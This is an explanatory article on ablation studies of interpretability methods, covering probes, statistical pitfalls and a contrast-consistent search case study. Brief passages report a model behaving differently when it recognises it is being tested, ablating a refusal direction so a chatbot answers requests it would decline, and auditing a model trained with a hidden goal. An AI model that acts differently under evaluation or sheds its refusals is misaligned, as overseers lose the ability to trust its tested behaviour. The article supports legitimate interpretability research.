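# Ablation studies of interpretability methods: testing whether each part of a method is needed

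## Interpretability methods with several parts, and ways to remove one

In an ablation study of an interpretability method, researchers remove or replace one part of the method, leave the rest alone and measure what changes. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning concerned with explaining what happens inside a neural network, such as which properties of a text it represents or how it arrives at an answer. Its methods often have many parts. A single method may combine a way of preparing text, a mathematical objective, a learned dictionary of concepts and a second language model that writes explanations in English. When such a method gives a good result, researchers usually use ablation to find out which part produced it.

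### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of input. In a language model, each piece is a word or part of a word. An activation in a large model contains thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in that space is also a list of numbers of the same length. Much interpretability work relies on the finding that some properties of the input correspond to movement along a single direction.

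Suppose a layer's activations had only two numbers. Two true sentences, "Paris is in France" and "Ice is cold", give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 2). Two false ones, "Paris is in Peru" and "Ice is hot", give (1, 2) and (1, 1). The true sentences average (4, 1.5) and the false ones (1, 1.5). The difference is (3, 0), so in this toy network the direction for truth runs along the first number.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. Here the probe can use the first number alone, classifying a statement as true if that number is above 2.5, halfway between the two averages. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding (3, 0) to the activation of "Paris is in Peru" changes it from (1, 2) to (4, 2), which the probe classifies as true. This doesn't show whether the network's later output also changes, so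 a steering experiment has to measure that output.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from the end of 2025, describes how Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%, largely because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers derived a vector representing awareness of being tested from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this vector, the rate rose to about 8%.

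### One probe, five parts

Even a simple probe has five parts. The first is the prompt format, the exact text that the network reads, such as the bare statement or the statement followed by "True or false?". The second is the layer, which matters because a property may be easy to read in the middle of a network and hard to read near either end. The third is normalisation, which typically subtracts each entry's average and divides by its standard deviation so that entries with large values do not dominate. The fourth is the training objective, which determines the probe's direction. The toy example took the difference between two averages, while logistic regression, a standard alternative, finds the direction that makes the correct labels most probable. The fifth is the decision threshold, which turns the probe's score into an answer.

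Written out, the probe answers "true" when

w · (a − μ)/σ > t

where a is the activation, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of each entry, w is the direction and t is the threshold. The prompt format and the layer fix a, normalisation supplies μ and σ, the objective yields w, and t is the cut-off.

Suppose a probe built around a new training objective reaches 90% accuracy. The objective may explain the result, but most of the accuracy may instead come from the prompt, or normalisation may have removed a nuisance that would have made any objective fail. Distinguishing these explanations requires rebuilding the probe with one part changed.

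A component is a separable part of an interpretability method. A component ablation starts from the full method, which has every component in place, and removes or replaces one component while leaving the others unchanged. The result is called an ablated variant. For a method with five components, removing each in turn requires six versions, including the full method. Testing every combination of components would require 32.

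### The other meaning of "ablation"

Interpretability researchers also use "ablation" for a different practice, called model ablation here, in which they switch off part of the network under study and observe how its behaviour changes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, describes two common ways to do this. Zero ablation sets the chosen values to zero, and mean ablation replaces them with their average over a set of training data. According to the survey, zero ablation often gives noisy results because it can cause disruptions that never arise naturally in the model. The Google DeepMind team is referring to model ablation when it writes that researchers can "ablate the refusal direction" to get a chatbot to answer requests it would have declined.

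The two kinds of ablation can give quite different pictures of the same system. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) studied DETR, a network that finds and labels objects in photographs. DETR's designers had already done the usual engineering ablation, training new versions with parts left out. Removing the whole encoder, the first half of the network's attention machinery, lowered average precision by 3.9 percentage points, while reading the answer from the first block of the decoder rather than the last lowered it by 8.2. On that evidence the decoder looked like the more sensitive half. Hütten and colleagues instead set random groups of attention weights in the trained network to zero, with 100 draws at each level of damage. Zeroing half of the encoder's attention weights lowered a measure of how well the predicted boxes fit the objects by 39 points,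 and the same damage to the decoder layers that read from the encoder lowered it by 26.

The figures can't be compared directly because the measures differ. But the order reversed, plausibly because a network trained without a part can learn to work without it, while a network that loses the part after training has no chance to adapt. Ablation before training tests whether the design needs the part, and ablation after training shows what the trained network has come to rely on.

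In interpretability, model ablation and component ablation are easier to tell apart because the network and the method are separate objects. One experiment can still involve both. Some methods find the important parts of a network by switching parts off, so model ablation is one of their components. Replacing zero ablation with mean ablation in such a method, with everything else fixed, is a component ablation.

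### Four ways to take a part away

The simplest way to test whether a method needs a part is to delete it. For example, one can run the probe on raw activations, without normalisation, and compare the accuracy. Deletion only works if the remaining parts still function. Without a training objective, a probe has no direction and produces no predictions, so deleting the objective can't show whether it was a good one.

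When a method cannot run without a part, researchers swap that part for the simplest standard alternative, such as logistic regression in place of a new objective or a plain question in place of an elaborate prompt. The comparison shows whether the original part is worth its complexity. The result depends heavily on the effort put into the substitute, since a carelessly tuned one will make almost any new part look valuable.

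Random or frozen values provide a narrower test, of whether a part's learned content matters or any part of the same shape would work as well. The part keeps its place and size but not its learned values. An experimenter might replace a trained direction with a random one and then set a new threshold, or hold a part at its random starting values while everything around it trains. Researchers have run this kind of test on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

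One can also leave the method whole and withhold the input it supposedly uses, to test whether the output depends on that input. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) cites an image classification example in which researchers masked the foreground of the pictures to check that their classifier was not predicting from the background. The corresponding test for a probe is to train a classifier on the words of the statement alone, without the activations. The same test is useful for verbalizers, which are language models that take in another model's activations and describe them in words, because a fluent description may depend more on the surrounding text than on the activations.

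### From brain surgery to machine learning

The word "ablation" comes from surgery. In the nineteenth century the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed small parts of animals' brains and observed how their behaviour changed. According to W. W. Norton's *Pierre Flourens and the Discrediting of Phrenology*, he wanted an experimental answer to the phrenologists, whose undisciplined observation appalled him. Hütten and colleagues credit Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, with bringing the term to technical systems in a mid-1970s tutorial on speech understanding. Newell argued that engineers often do not know what each part of a system contributes, even when they built every part themselves, and that removing parts is a practical way to find out.

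Experiments of this kind followed almost at once. In *Experiments In Speech Understanding System Control*, Paxton (1976) tested every combination of four design choices in a speech system on 60 simulated utterances. One choice was whether to work through an utterance from left to right or outwards from an "island" in the middle. He analysed the effects of the choices both separately and together. The surgical sense of "ablation" returned later, when *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) proposed studying trained networks by damaging them, much as neuroscientists study damaged brains, which is a form of model ablation.

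By 2018 component ablations were a familiar but unreliable part of machine learning papers. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) listed "failure to identify the sources of empirical gains" among four bad habits of the field. They wrote that authors too often propose many changes at once without proper ablations, when only one change is responsible for the improvement, so readers believe they need all of them. Their main example came from language modelling, where Melis and colleagues had shown that a series of published gains credited to new network architectures came from better tuning of settings such as the learning rate. With equal tuning, a design hardly modified since 1997 performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt also cautioned that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that it can require more computing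 power than a research group has.

Two years later, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) provided one of the best-documented examples supporting the complaint in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. They compared two algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits how much the program's behaviour can change in one update. Its successor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), aims to do the same with less computation. It uses clipping, which means that once an action has become much more or much less likely than before, further change in that direction no longer improves the training objective. PPO scored better, and researchers widely attributed this to clipping.

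Engstrom and colleagues read the standard code and found nine further differences that the PPO paper had barely described or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. Their computing power limited them to testing four of these, which they did in all 16 combinations. Three of the four were necessary for the highest scores. They then ran each of the two algorithms with and without the code-level details, and also ran PPO without its clipping. The table gives average rewards on three simulated walking and hopping tasks, with each average estimated from at least 80 trained agents.

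| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without the details | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without the details | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO with details, no clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

On Hopper, adding the details raised either algorithm's score by roughly a fifth, while the choice of algorithm made little difference. On Humanoid, the older algorithm with the details added beat PPO by more than 200 points. The details also affected how much the program's behaviour changed with each update, which clipping was supposed to control.

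The evidence that clipping itself is unnecessary is weaker. The version without it scored 13% lower than PPO on Walker2d, well outside the margins of error, though it came close on Hopper and scored slightly higher on Humanoid. Engstrom and colleagues also searched for the best set of details for the version without clipping, while PPO kept its published configuration, so the two differed in more than clipping. The comparison shows that an algorithm without clipping can do well, but it does not isolate what clipping adds.

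### One change at a time, and no answer key

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave the same advice for interpretability in May 2025, in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*. If researchers add changes A, B and C to a standard method and test only the original and the version with all three, nobody can tell which changes matter. Nanda recommends removing one change at a time and observing the effect. This takes few experiments, but it can miss how a change's effect depends on the rest of the method. On Humanoid, removing the code-level details from PPO lowers its score by 132 points, and only the crossed design, which tests both PPO and TRPO with and without those details, shows that they add 444 points to TRPO's score.

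Nanda complains that his own field neglects strong comparisons. He says researchers show that a technique gets "decent" results when they should show that it beats what people would otherwise use. He finds this especially common in mechanistic interpretability, where qualitative evidence plays a large role. The later Google DeepMind post builds on this advice with "method minimalism", which means starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or steering, and adding complexity only after these have failed. A team that works this way tests the ablated variant before building the full method.

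Interpretability needs ablation studies more than most fields do, because there is usually no known correct explanation of what happens inside a network. Engstrom and colleagues could measure rewards, and an image classifier's output can be checked against a label. The Google DeepMind post describes the work as testing hypotheses about complex phenomena "with no clear ground truth". A useless part can stay in a method for a long time, because the explanations it helps to produce still read well and nobody can show that they are wrong.

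Researchers have partly got around this by training models to have a known secret. In one experiment that the post cites, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal, and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to discover it. Such a model makes it possible to check whether an ablated version of a method still finds the goal. However, a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training, and most studies have no planted answer. They score methods on a stand-in for correctness, such as how well a written description predicts when some part of the network will be active. Ablation can then show which parts of the method raise that score, but not whether a higher score means a truer explanation.

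## What follows when a method works as well without a part

Suppose the designers of the earlier probe credit its 90% accuracy to their new training objective. A colleague replaces the objective with ordinary logistic regression, changes nothing else and also gets 90%. The first result is still correct, but it no longer supports the claim about the objective, because the probe reaches the same accuracy without it.

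Crediting a part with a result means claiming that the result would have been worse without it. Testing that claim requires comparing the full method's score with that of the ablated variant, which lacks the part. If the two scores are about the same, the full method would probably have scored well even if the part didn't work as its designers describe, so the good score isn't evidence that it does.

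A likelihood ratio makes the argument exact. Let E be the full method's score, H1 the hypothesis that the objective does its claimed work, and H0 the hypothesis that it contributes nothing. The ratio is

P(E | H1) / P(E | H0)

where P(E | H) is the probability of getting E if H is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, the evidence supports H1 over H0 if and only if the ratio is above 1, and the size of the ratio measures how strong the support is.

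Before the ablation, the designers can only guess how likely the probe's score would be if its objective did nothing. Suppose a score near 90% has a probability of 0.8 if the objective works as claimed. If logistic regression had reached only 60%, the probe's 90% might have a probability of 0.05 if the objective did nothing, which makes the ratio of the two probabilities 16. Since logistic regression in fact reaches 90%, the second probability is also about 0.8 and the ratio is about 1, so the score is not evidence that the objective works. A score of 99% wouldn't be evidence either if it were equally likely under both hypotheses. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* likewise says that the results of an experiment should differ a lot depending on which hypothesis is true.

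The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, distrusts likelihood ratios, but her own requirement leads to the same verdict. She holds that data support a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with them and probably would not have passed the test so well had it been false. The claim that the probe's objective works fails the second condition, because the probe scores as well without it. Mayo objects that likelihood ratios compare two hypotheses when others may be available. A single white swan favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black" by an infinite ratio, yet it hardly tests the 90% figure. Her objection matters most when removing the objective does lower the score. The drop favours "the objective works as claimed" over "the objective contributes nothing", but the objective may help for some reason its designers never considered.

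### Unjustified, useless and harmful

When a variant without a part matches the full method, the test does not justify including that part. This doesn't show that the part is useless, because it might still help on other tasks, on other measures, or with a different combination of the other parts. Showing that the part is harmful would require the variant to score higher than the full method by more than chance variation would explain.

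Whether a part appears to be needed can depend on the task. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small Mamba networks with and without a short convolution, which combines neighbouring positions in the input. Removing it lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on a task about reordering three objects, and by 6.8 points on parity, which is tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. On a third task, counting how deeply brackets are nested, the networks without the convolution scored 4.0 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who had run only the bracket task might have concluded that the convolution was useless or even harmful.

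A null result can still refute a narrow claim. If the designers of a probe had claimed that their objective adds five points on this test, a precise comparison that found no gain would show they were wrong. The objective might still help on other data, a point Krishnamachari (2026) makes about ablations in general in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*. The distinction matters for contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a direction for truth without labelled examples, because researchers dispute how much its logical objective contributes.

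### Parts that can stand in for each other

The leave-one-out effect of part i is

f(all) − f(all without i)

where f is the score. It can be close to zero for a part that matters a great deal, if another part does the same job. Take a method with two optional parts, A and B:

| Parts present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 60 |
| A alone | 80 |
| B alone | 80 |
| Both | 81 |

Removing A lowers the score from 81 to 80, so A's leave-one-out effect is 1 point. The same holds for B. A researcher who deleted both parts because each effect is small would lower the score by 21 points.

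The reason is an interaction, which means that the effect of one part depends on whether the other is present. Its size is

f(both) − f(A alone) − f(B alone) + f(neither) = 81 − 80 − 80 + 60 = −19

The negative sign means that the parts overlap, whereas a positive sign would mean that they help each other. If the score were 60 with neither part or only one, and 80 with both, the interaction would be +20. Removing either part would then lower the score by 20, so the two leave-one-out effects would add up to 40, twice the total gain.

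The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to divide the credit among parts. It is the average amount a part adds to the score across every order in which the parts could be added. A adds 20 points if it goes in first and 1 if it goes in second, so its Shapley value is 10.5. B also gets 10.5, and the two sum to the full gain of 21. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, set out the conditions that make this division fair. For example, a part that never changes the score gets nothing, and two parts that always make the same difference get equal shares. They also proved that leave-one-out effects are not Shapley values except in a degenerate case. With n parts, the leave-one-out effect covers only the orders in which the part goes in last, which are one in n of the total. Their paper is about the words and internal representations of a language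 model, but the same algebra applies to the parts of a method.

The leave-one-out effect is the right number for deciding whether to simplify the finished method by dropping A, because removing A does lower the score by 1 point. It is badly misleading as a measure of how much credit A deserves for the method's success. The Shapley value doesn't show whether the parts overlap, since two unrelated parts that each add 10.5 points would get the same values as A and B. The four scores in the table are more informative than either summary.

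Testing every combination of a method's k parts, known as a full factorial design, takes 2^k versions of the method, while leave-one-out takes only k + 1. For ten parts, that is 1,024 versions against 11, or 10,240 training runs against 110 if each version is repeated with ten random seeds. Adding parts to a bare baseline one at a time also takes only k + 1 versions, but the credit each part gets then depends on the order in which they are added. In the example, whichever part is added first gets 20 points and the other gets 1.

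One compromise is to estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. Ten orders of ten parts need at most 92 versions, though Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that such estimates can be loose. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on a recommendation system, describes a design that tests three parts in all eight combinations, with the same training budget for each, and adds a fourth part only to the best and most informative of the eight. The design also tests the full system with each part removed in turn. The precaution that takes the least computation is to add one version to a leave-one-out study for each pair of parts that plausibly do the same job, with both parts removed.

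### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Scores vary from run to run, because training usually starts from random values and takes the data in a random order. Researchers therefore train each version of the method several times and test whether the average scores differ. When the test finds no significant difference, they often report that the part makes no difference.

If removing a part makes no statistically significant difference, that does not show the part is unnecessary. A standard significance test assumes there is no difference and rejects that assumption if the data would then be surprising. Failing to reject it may only mean that there were too few runs. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable". The error is also widespread outside machine learning. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found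 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them based this conclusion on a non-significant result.

An experiment can show that a difference is too small to matter, but not that it is exactly zero. Researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and this threshold is called the equivalence margin. In the standard procedure, two one-sided tests, they try to reject both the hypothesis that the full method is better by at least the margin and the hypothesis that it is worse by at least the margin. In practice, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies within the margin on either side of zero.

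Suppose a researcher trains a full method and its ablated variant with 10 seeds each. The scores in each group have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the full method's average is 0.5 points higher. The standard error of the difference is

2 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.89

and the 90% interval runs from about −1.1 to 2.1. A significance test finds nothing, since zero is well inside the interval. The data support equivalence within 3 points. They do not support equivalence within 1 point, because the full method could plausibly be 2 points better. Lakens calls a result "undetermined" when it shows neither a difference nor equivalence, and with a margin of 1 this result is undetermined.

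Halving the equivalence margin roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. According to Lakens's table of sample sizes, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 1 point here would take about 70 runs of each version, even if the two were truly identical. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, re-examined a comparison of two training methods that had used two runs of each. The methods came within 0.006 of each other on AUROC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation of two classes, but the test could not establish equivalence within 0.01. Knopov and Shvai calculated that two runs had only about a 3% chance of doing so, and that 12 would be needed for an 80% chance. The estimate of 12 is itself very uncertain, with a 95% range from 4 to 3,542, because two runs give so little information about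 the variation between runs.

Testing each run on more examples makes the score of each trained version more precise, but the scores still differ from one training run to the next. In simulations where runs varied a lot, Knopov and Shvai found that intervals based only on the variation between test examples contained the true difference about 53% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Many probes are trained without any randomness, so for them the equivalent of a new seed is a new sample of training statements.

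Whether two versions count as equivalent also depends on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ways of routing text through language models that consist of many sub-networks. With a margin of 0.02 on the models' prediction error, five of ten pairs of designs were equivalent, and with a margin of 0.03 all ten were. The paper also tests a different kind of router to check that the measurements can detect a real difference. Models using it had an error 0.033 lower, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.041. But the paper also reports results for a margin of 0.05, under which even this router would count as equivalent.

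For an ablation, a sensible margin is the smallest gain that would justify keeping the part. Knopov and Shvai defend their margin of 0.01 by arguing that a smaller improvement would not justify the extra complexity of the newer method, though they acknowledge that it was chosen only at the analysis stage of the original study. Equivalence tests have begun to appear in interpretability too. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses one to compare linear probes with small neural-network probes across ten models. Its margin of 0.03 is twice an empirical tolerance for differences between a model's best layers.

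A researcher who wants to drop a part often needs only half of the test, which is to show that the variant is not worse by more than the margin, because it doesn't matter if the variant is better. Statisticians call this non-inferiority.

### Measuring from chance

Even a precise comparison can mislead if researchers report it as a ratio of raw scores. Suppose a full method answers 90% of true-or-false questions correctly and its ablated variant answers 75%. By this ratio, the variant keeps 83% of the full method's performance, but random guessing, which would score 50%, keeps 56%.

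The above-chance share corrects for this:

(ablated variant − chance) / (full method − chance)

The above-chance share here is (75 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 62.5%, and a variant that guesses gets zero. If the questions had four possible answers, chance would be 25% and the same two scores would give a share of 77%. Jiang reports the relative drop, which is 1 minus the above-chance share.

The share is unreliable when the full method barely beats guessing, because small errors then change it a lot. If chance is 50%, the full method scores 54% and a variant scores 52%, the share is 50%, but one more point for the variant raises it to 75%. The right value for chance can also be unclear. If 70% of the statements in a test are true, a classifier that always answers "true" scores 70%, so chance is 70%, not 50%. In one of Jiang's tasks, counting brackets in Python code, some answers were so rare that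 ordinary accuracy and accuracy averaged over the possible answers differed by up to 55 percentage points.

### Faults in the comparison

Some null results and apparent drops come from how researchers ran the comparison. A common mistake is to keep settings that suited the full method, such as its learning rate, so that a drop reflects the settings rather than the missing part.

Giving the variant too much help distorts the result in the other direction. On the parity task, Jiang trained several ablated variants for 40 passes through the data, compared with 30 for the standard networks, and used larger batches and a higher learning rate so that the variants wouldn't be at a disadvantage. If a variant still does worse with this much help, that is strong evidence that the part is needed, but if it catches up, the extra training may have made up for the missing part. Jiang also tested a transformer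 with an added gate, and narrowed another layer from 512 units to 384 to keep the network about the same size. Because this changed two things at once, Jiang doesn't attribute the outcome to the gate.

Another fault is using a score so close to its minimum or maximum that it may not show the effect of a removal. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on two tasks. The model got 0.0% of simple sums right and 99.5% of exercises in copying a word from earlier in the text. No removal could lower its accuracy on the sums, and on the copying task a removal could greatly reduce the probability of the right word without changing the model's answer. Huang therefore used the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which can rise or fall on both tasks.

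A score can also have room to rise or fall and still not measure what the part does. Suppose one part of a probe adjusts its outputs so that statements it rates as 80% likely to be true are true 80% of the time. Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each statement falls. If the adjustment moves no statement across the threshold, removing it doesn't change accuracy, although the probabilities become wrong. Tests with random values have raised a similar doubt about some benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. A simple check is to remove something that must matter, such as the labels that a probe trains on, and confirm that the score falls.

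### Checking that the part is really gone

A null result is also no evidence that a part is unnecessary if the ablation failed to remove it. The clearest evidence of this problem comes from model ablation, in which researchers try to delete something from the network itself, but it affects any component ablation that withholds information from a method.

Huang's study began with an error in existing code for switching off a single attention head in GPT-2 small. Each layer of the model has 12 of these heads, which carry information from one word to another, and the layer mixes their outputs before passing them on. The code set a slice of the layer's output to zero after the mixing, so it removed a little of what every head had contributed. Huang wrote a corrected version that acts before the mixing and compared the two on all 144 heads in the model. The two versions' estimates of each head's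 importance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

With the corrected version, Huang chose the five heads that mattered most on half of the copying exercises and measured their effect on the other half. Switching off one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average. The average effect was 0.03 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.05 for 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads. None of these sets had as large an effect as the chosen five, which rules out the possibility that any five heads would have done as much damage.

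The chosen heads affected copying more than arithmetic, but 7.8% of random sets of heads showed at least as large a gap. In a larger repeat that Huang had committed to in advance, the figure was 27.4%. These results do not show that the heads are specific to copying. The gap was clear in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model.

Jiang found that deleting a probe's direction from a network's activations can leave behind the information the probe was trained to read. Researchers often train a probe to read some property from a layer, delete the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the network still performs its task. If it does, they conclude that the network did not need the property. Jiang also trained a new probe on the activations after the deletion. In a Mamba network trained on parity, the original probe had an accuracy of 0.987 and the new one 0.988. Across 60 combinations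 of task, network and seed, 58 of the new probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

Jiang explains this with a network whose activation contains two numbers, both equal to the property y. A probe may read only the first number. Deleting the probe's direction turns (y, y) into (0, y), which ruins that probe, but a new one can read y from the second number. Whether the network's own performance suffers depends on which number its later layers use. Neither outcome shows whether the network needs y, since the second number still equals y.

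To remove the property more thoroughly, Jiang used an existing technique, iterative nullspace projection. It trains a linear probe, deletes the probe's direction, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe beats chance or it reaches a limit. The limit was 100 directions in networks with 128 numbers per activation. As a control, Jiang deleted the same number of random directions.

Deleting the whole set of directions instead of just one changed the conclusion. On parity and the reordering task, Jiang reports that deleting a single direction removed at most 4.9% of above-chance accuracy. Deleting the whole set removed between 78% and 98% in nine out of ten combinations of task and network, while random deletions removed no more than 4%. However, an appendix lists single-direction drops of 19% and 32% for two networks on parity, which contradict the 4.9% maximum, so the contrast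 may be less sharp than the main results suggest. On the bracket task, the full set took up most of the activation, and deleting that many random directions was also destructive. Deleting only 32 directions from the set removed 83% of the transformer's above-chance accuracy, compared with 4% for random directions.

Even this removal is incomplete. In most of the small networks and most of the larger ones, the procedure reached its limit before the probes fell to chance. It also removes only what a linear probe can read, and a network might use the information in another form. One of the Mamba networks trained on parity did give a convincing null result. After 23 deletions, a new probe scored 0.514, where chance is 0.5, so the property was no longer linearly readable at that layer, but the network still solved the task.

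Before concluding from a component ablation that a method does not need some piece of information, researchers can train a new classifier on the remaining inputs to see whether it can recover that information.

### Stability, cost, guarantees and generalisation

When a part does not raise a method's score, the designers sometimes reply that the part has other merits. This may be true, but each merit is a new claim that the original score does not support.

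If researchers claim that the part makes results more stable, they should measure how much scores vary across seeds with and without it. This takes more runs than most studies have. With ten runs of each version, a standard test can detect a difference in variability only if one standard deviation is at least about twice the other. If the claim is that the part saves resources, researchers have to measure the saving and also show that quality has not dropped. Krishnamachari gives the example of a scheduler that uses 40% less computing power while its delays stay within 2% of the standard one's, with a confidence interval for each figure. For a probe, the saving might be in labelled examples, in which case the comparison should show how each version performs as the number of labels decreases.

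If a part is included because it provides a mathematical guarantee, an ablation cannot disprove the theorem behind it. But the theorem holds only under its assumptions, so researchers have to check whether real activations satisfy them. They also have to show that the method without the part sometimes violates the guaranteed property in practice. If it never does, the guarantee may still reassure users, but it has not changed any result.

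Testing whether a part helps a method generalise requires data unlike the data on which the designers tuned the method. Suppose the full probe and a variant without the part both score 90% on statements about cities, but on statements about arithmetic the full probe scores 85% and the variant 60%. The second test would then support the claim that the part helps the probe generalise, which the first test could not. A part may even lower the main score and still be necessary, for instance if it stops the method from reaching a high score in a way that defeats its purpose.

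These defences are weaker when they come after the ablation. If a designer tests for five other benefits that don't exist, and the tests are independent with a 5% false alarm rate each, there is a 23% chance that at least one benefit will appear to be real. Krishnamachari advises choosing one main measure and a few secondary ones before running the experiment, and reporting all of them whatever the results.

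## Removing the logical loss from contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a probe built around a new training objective, but it performed only slightly better than versions trained with standard objectives. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations, without labelled examples. Labels come from people, who can be wrong and may be unable to judge the hardest questions. Burns and colleagues relied instead on the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and argued that few other properties represented in a language model would satisfy such a constraint.

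### How CCS works

CCS first builds contrast pairs, each consisting of two versions of one input that differ only in the attached answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model processes both texts, and CCS takes an activation from each, φ(x⁺) for the "Yes" version and φ(x⁻) for the "No" version.

These activations differ for two reasons: the texts end in different words, and one text is true while the other is false. To remove the effect of the wording, CCS normalises the two halves of the data separately. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation, μ⁺, from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation, μ⁻, from every "No" activation:

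φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺  and  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, but they report that this is not essential.

CCS then trains a probe that turns each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b)

Here θ is the direction, b is a learned constant called the bias, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

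consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term pushes the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero. Some examples:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
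| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). If p(x⁺) is 0.9 and p(x⁻) is 0.2, the average is 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the answer is "Yes".

Swapping the two probabilities does not change the loss, as the first two rows show. A probe that classifies every true statement as false therefore has the same loss as a perfect one. When Burns and colleagues measured accuracy, they scored both ways of assigning "Yes" and "No" to the probe's output and kept the higher score.

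### Replacing the loss

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five language models. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression trained on labels gave 83.7%.

Burns and colleagues also tested two methods that keep the contrast pairs and the normalisation but drop the logical loss. Both work on the difference between the two activations in each pair, φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻). One uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most, and answers according to which side of zero a difference falls on. The other, bimodal salience search, looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups. It resembles linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating labelled groups, but needs no labels. The original version of *Discovering Latent Knowledge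 in Language Models Without Supervision* gives these accuracies:

| Model | CCS | Bimodal search | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| DeBERTa | 78.5 | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| GPT-J | 61.7 | 60.7 | 59.9 |
| T5 | 71.5 | 69.7 | 66.7 |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1 | 79.3 | 78.3 |
| Mean of these five | 71.2 | 69.8 | 69.2 |
| T0 (left out of the mean) | 77.6 | 76.7 | 58.9 |

Bimodal search reaches 98% of CCS's mean accuracy and PCA reaches 97%. Counting only accuracy above the 50% chance level, the shares are 93% and 91%. The standard deviations are 3.2 for CCS, 4.3 for bimodal search and 4.7 for PCA. They measure how much accuracy varies between prompt wordings, so they are not margins of error for the means. In a later version of the paper, the two alternatives score slightly higher, at 70.2% and 70.1%.

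This does not show that the methods are equivalent. Burns and colleagues report a standard error of at most 0.8 points for such averages. If we treat the two scores as independent, a 90% interval for CCS's lead over PCA is about 0.1 to 3.9 points.

The average also leaves out T0, the model on which PCA did worst. Burns and colleagues excluded it because it was trained on nine of the ten datasets, which made its direct answers look unfairly good. That reason is weaker when comparing two probes that read the same activations. Including T0 increases CCS's lead over PCA from 2.0 to 4.8 points. However, bimodal search comes within a point of CCS on T0, so the poor result there seems to reflect a weakness of PCA and is not evidence that a probe needs the logical loss.

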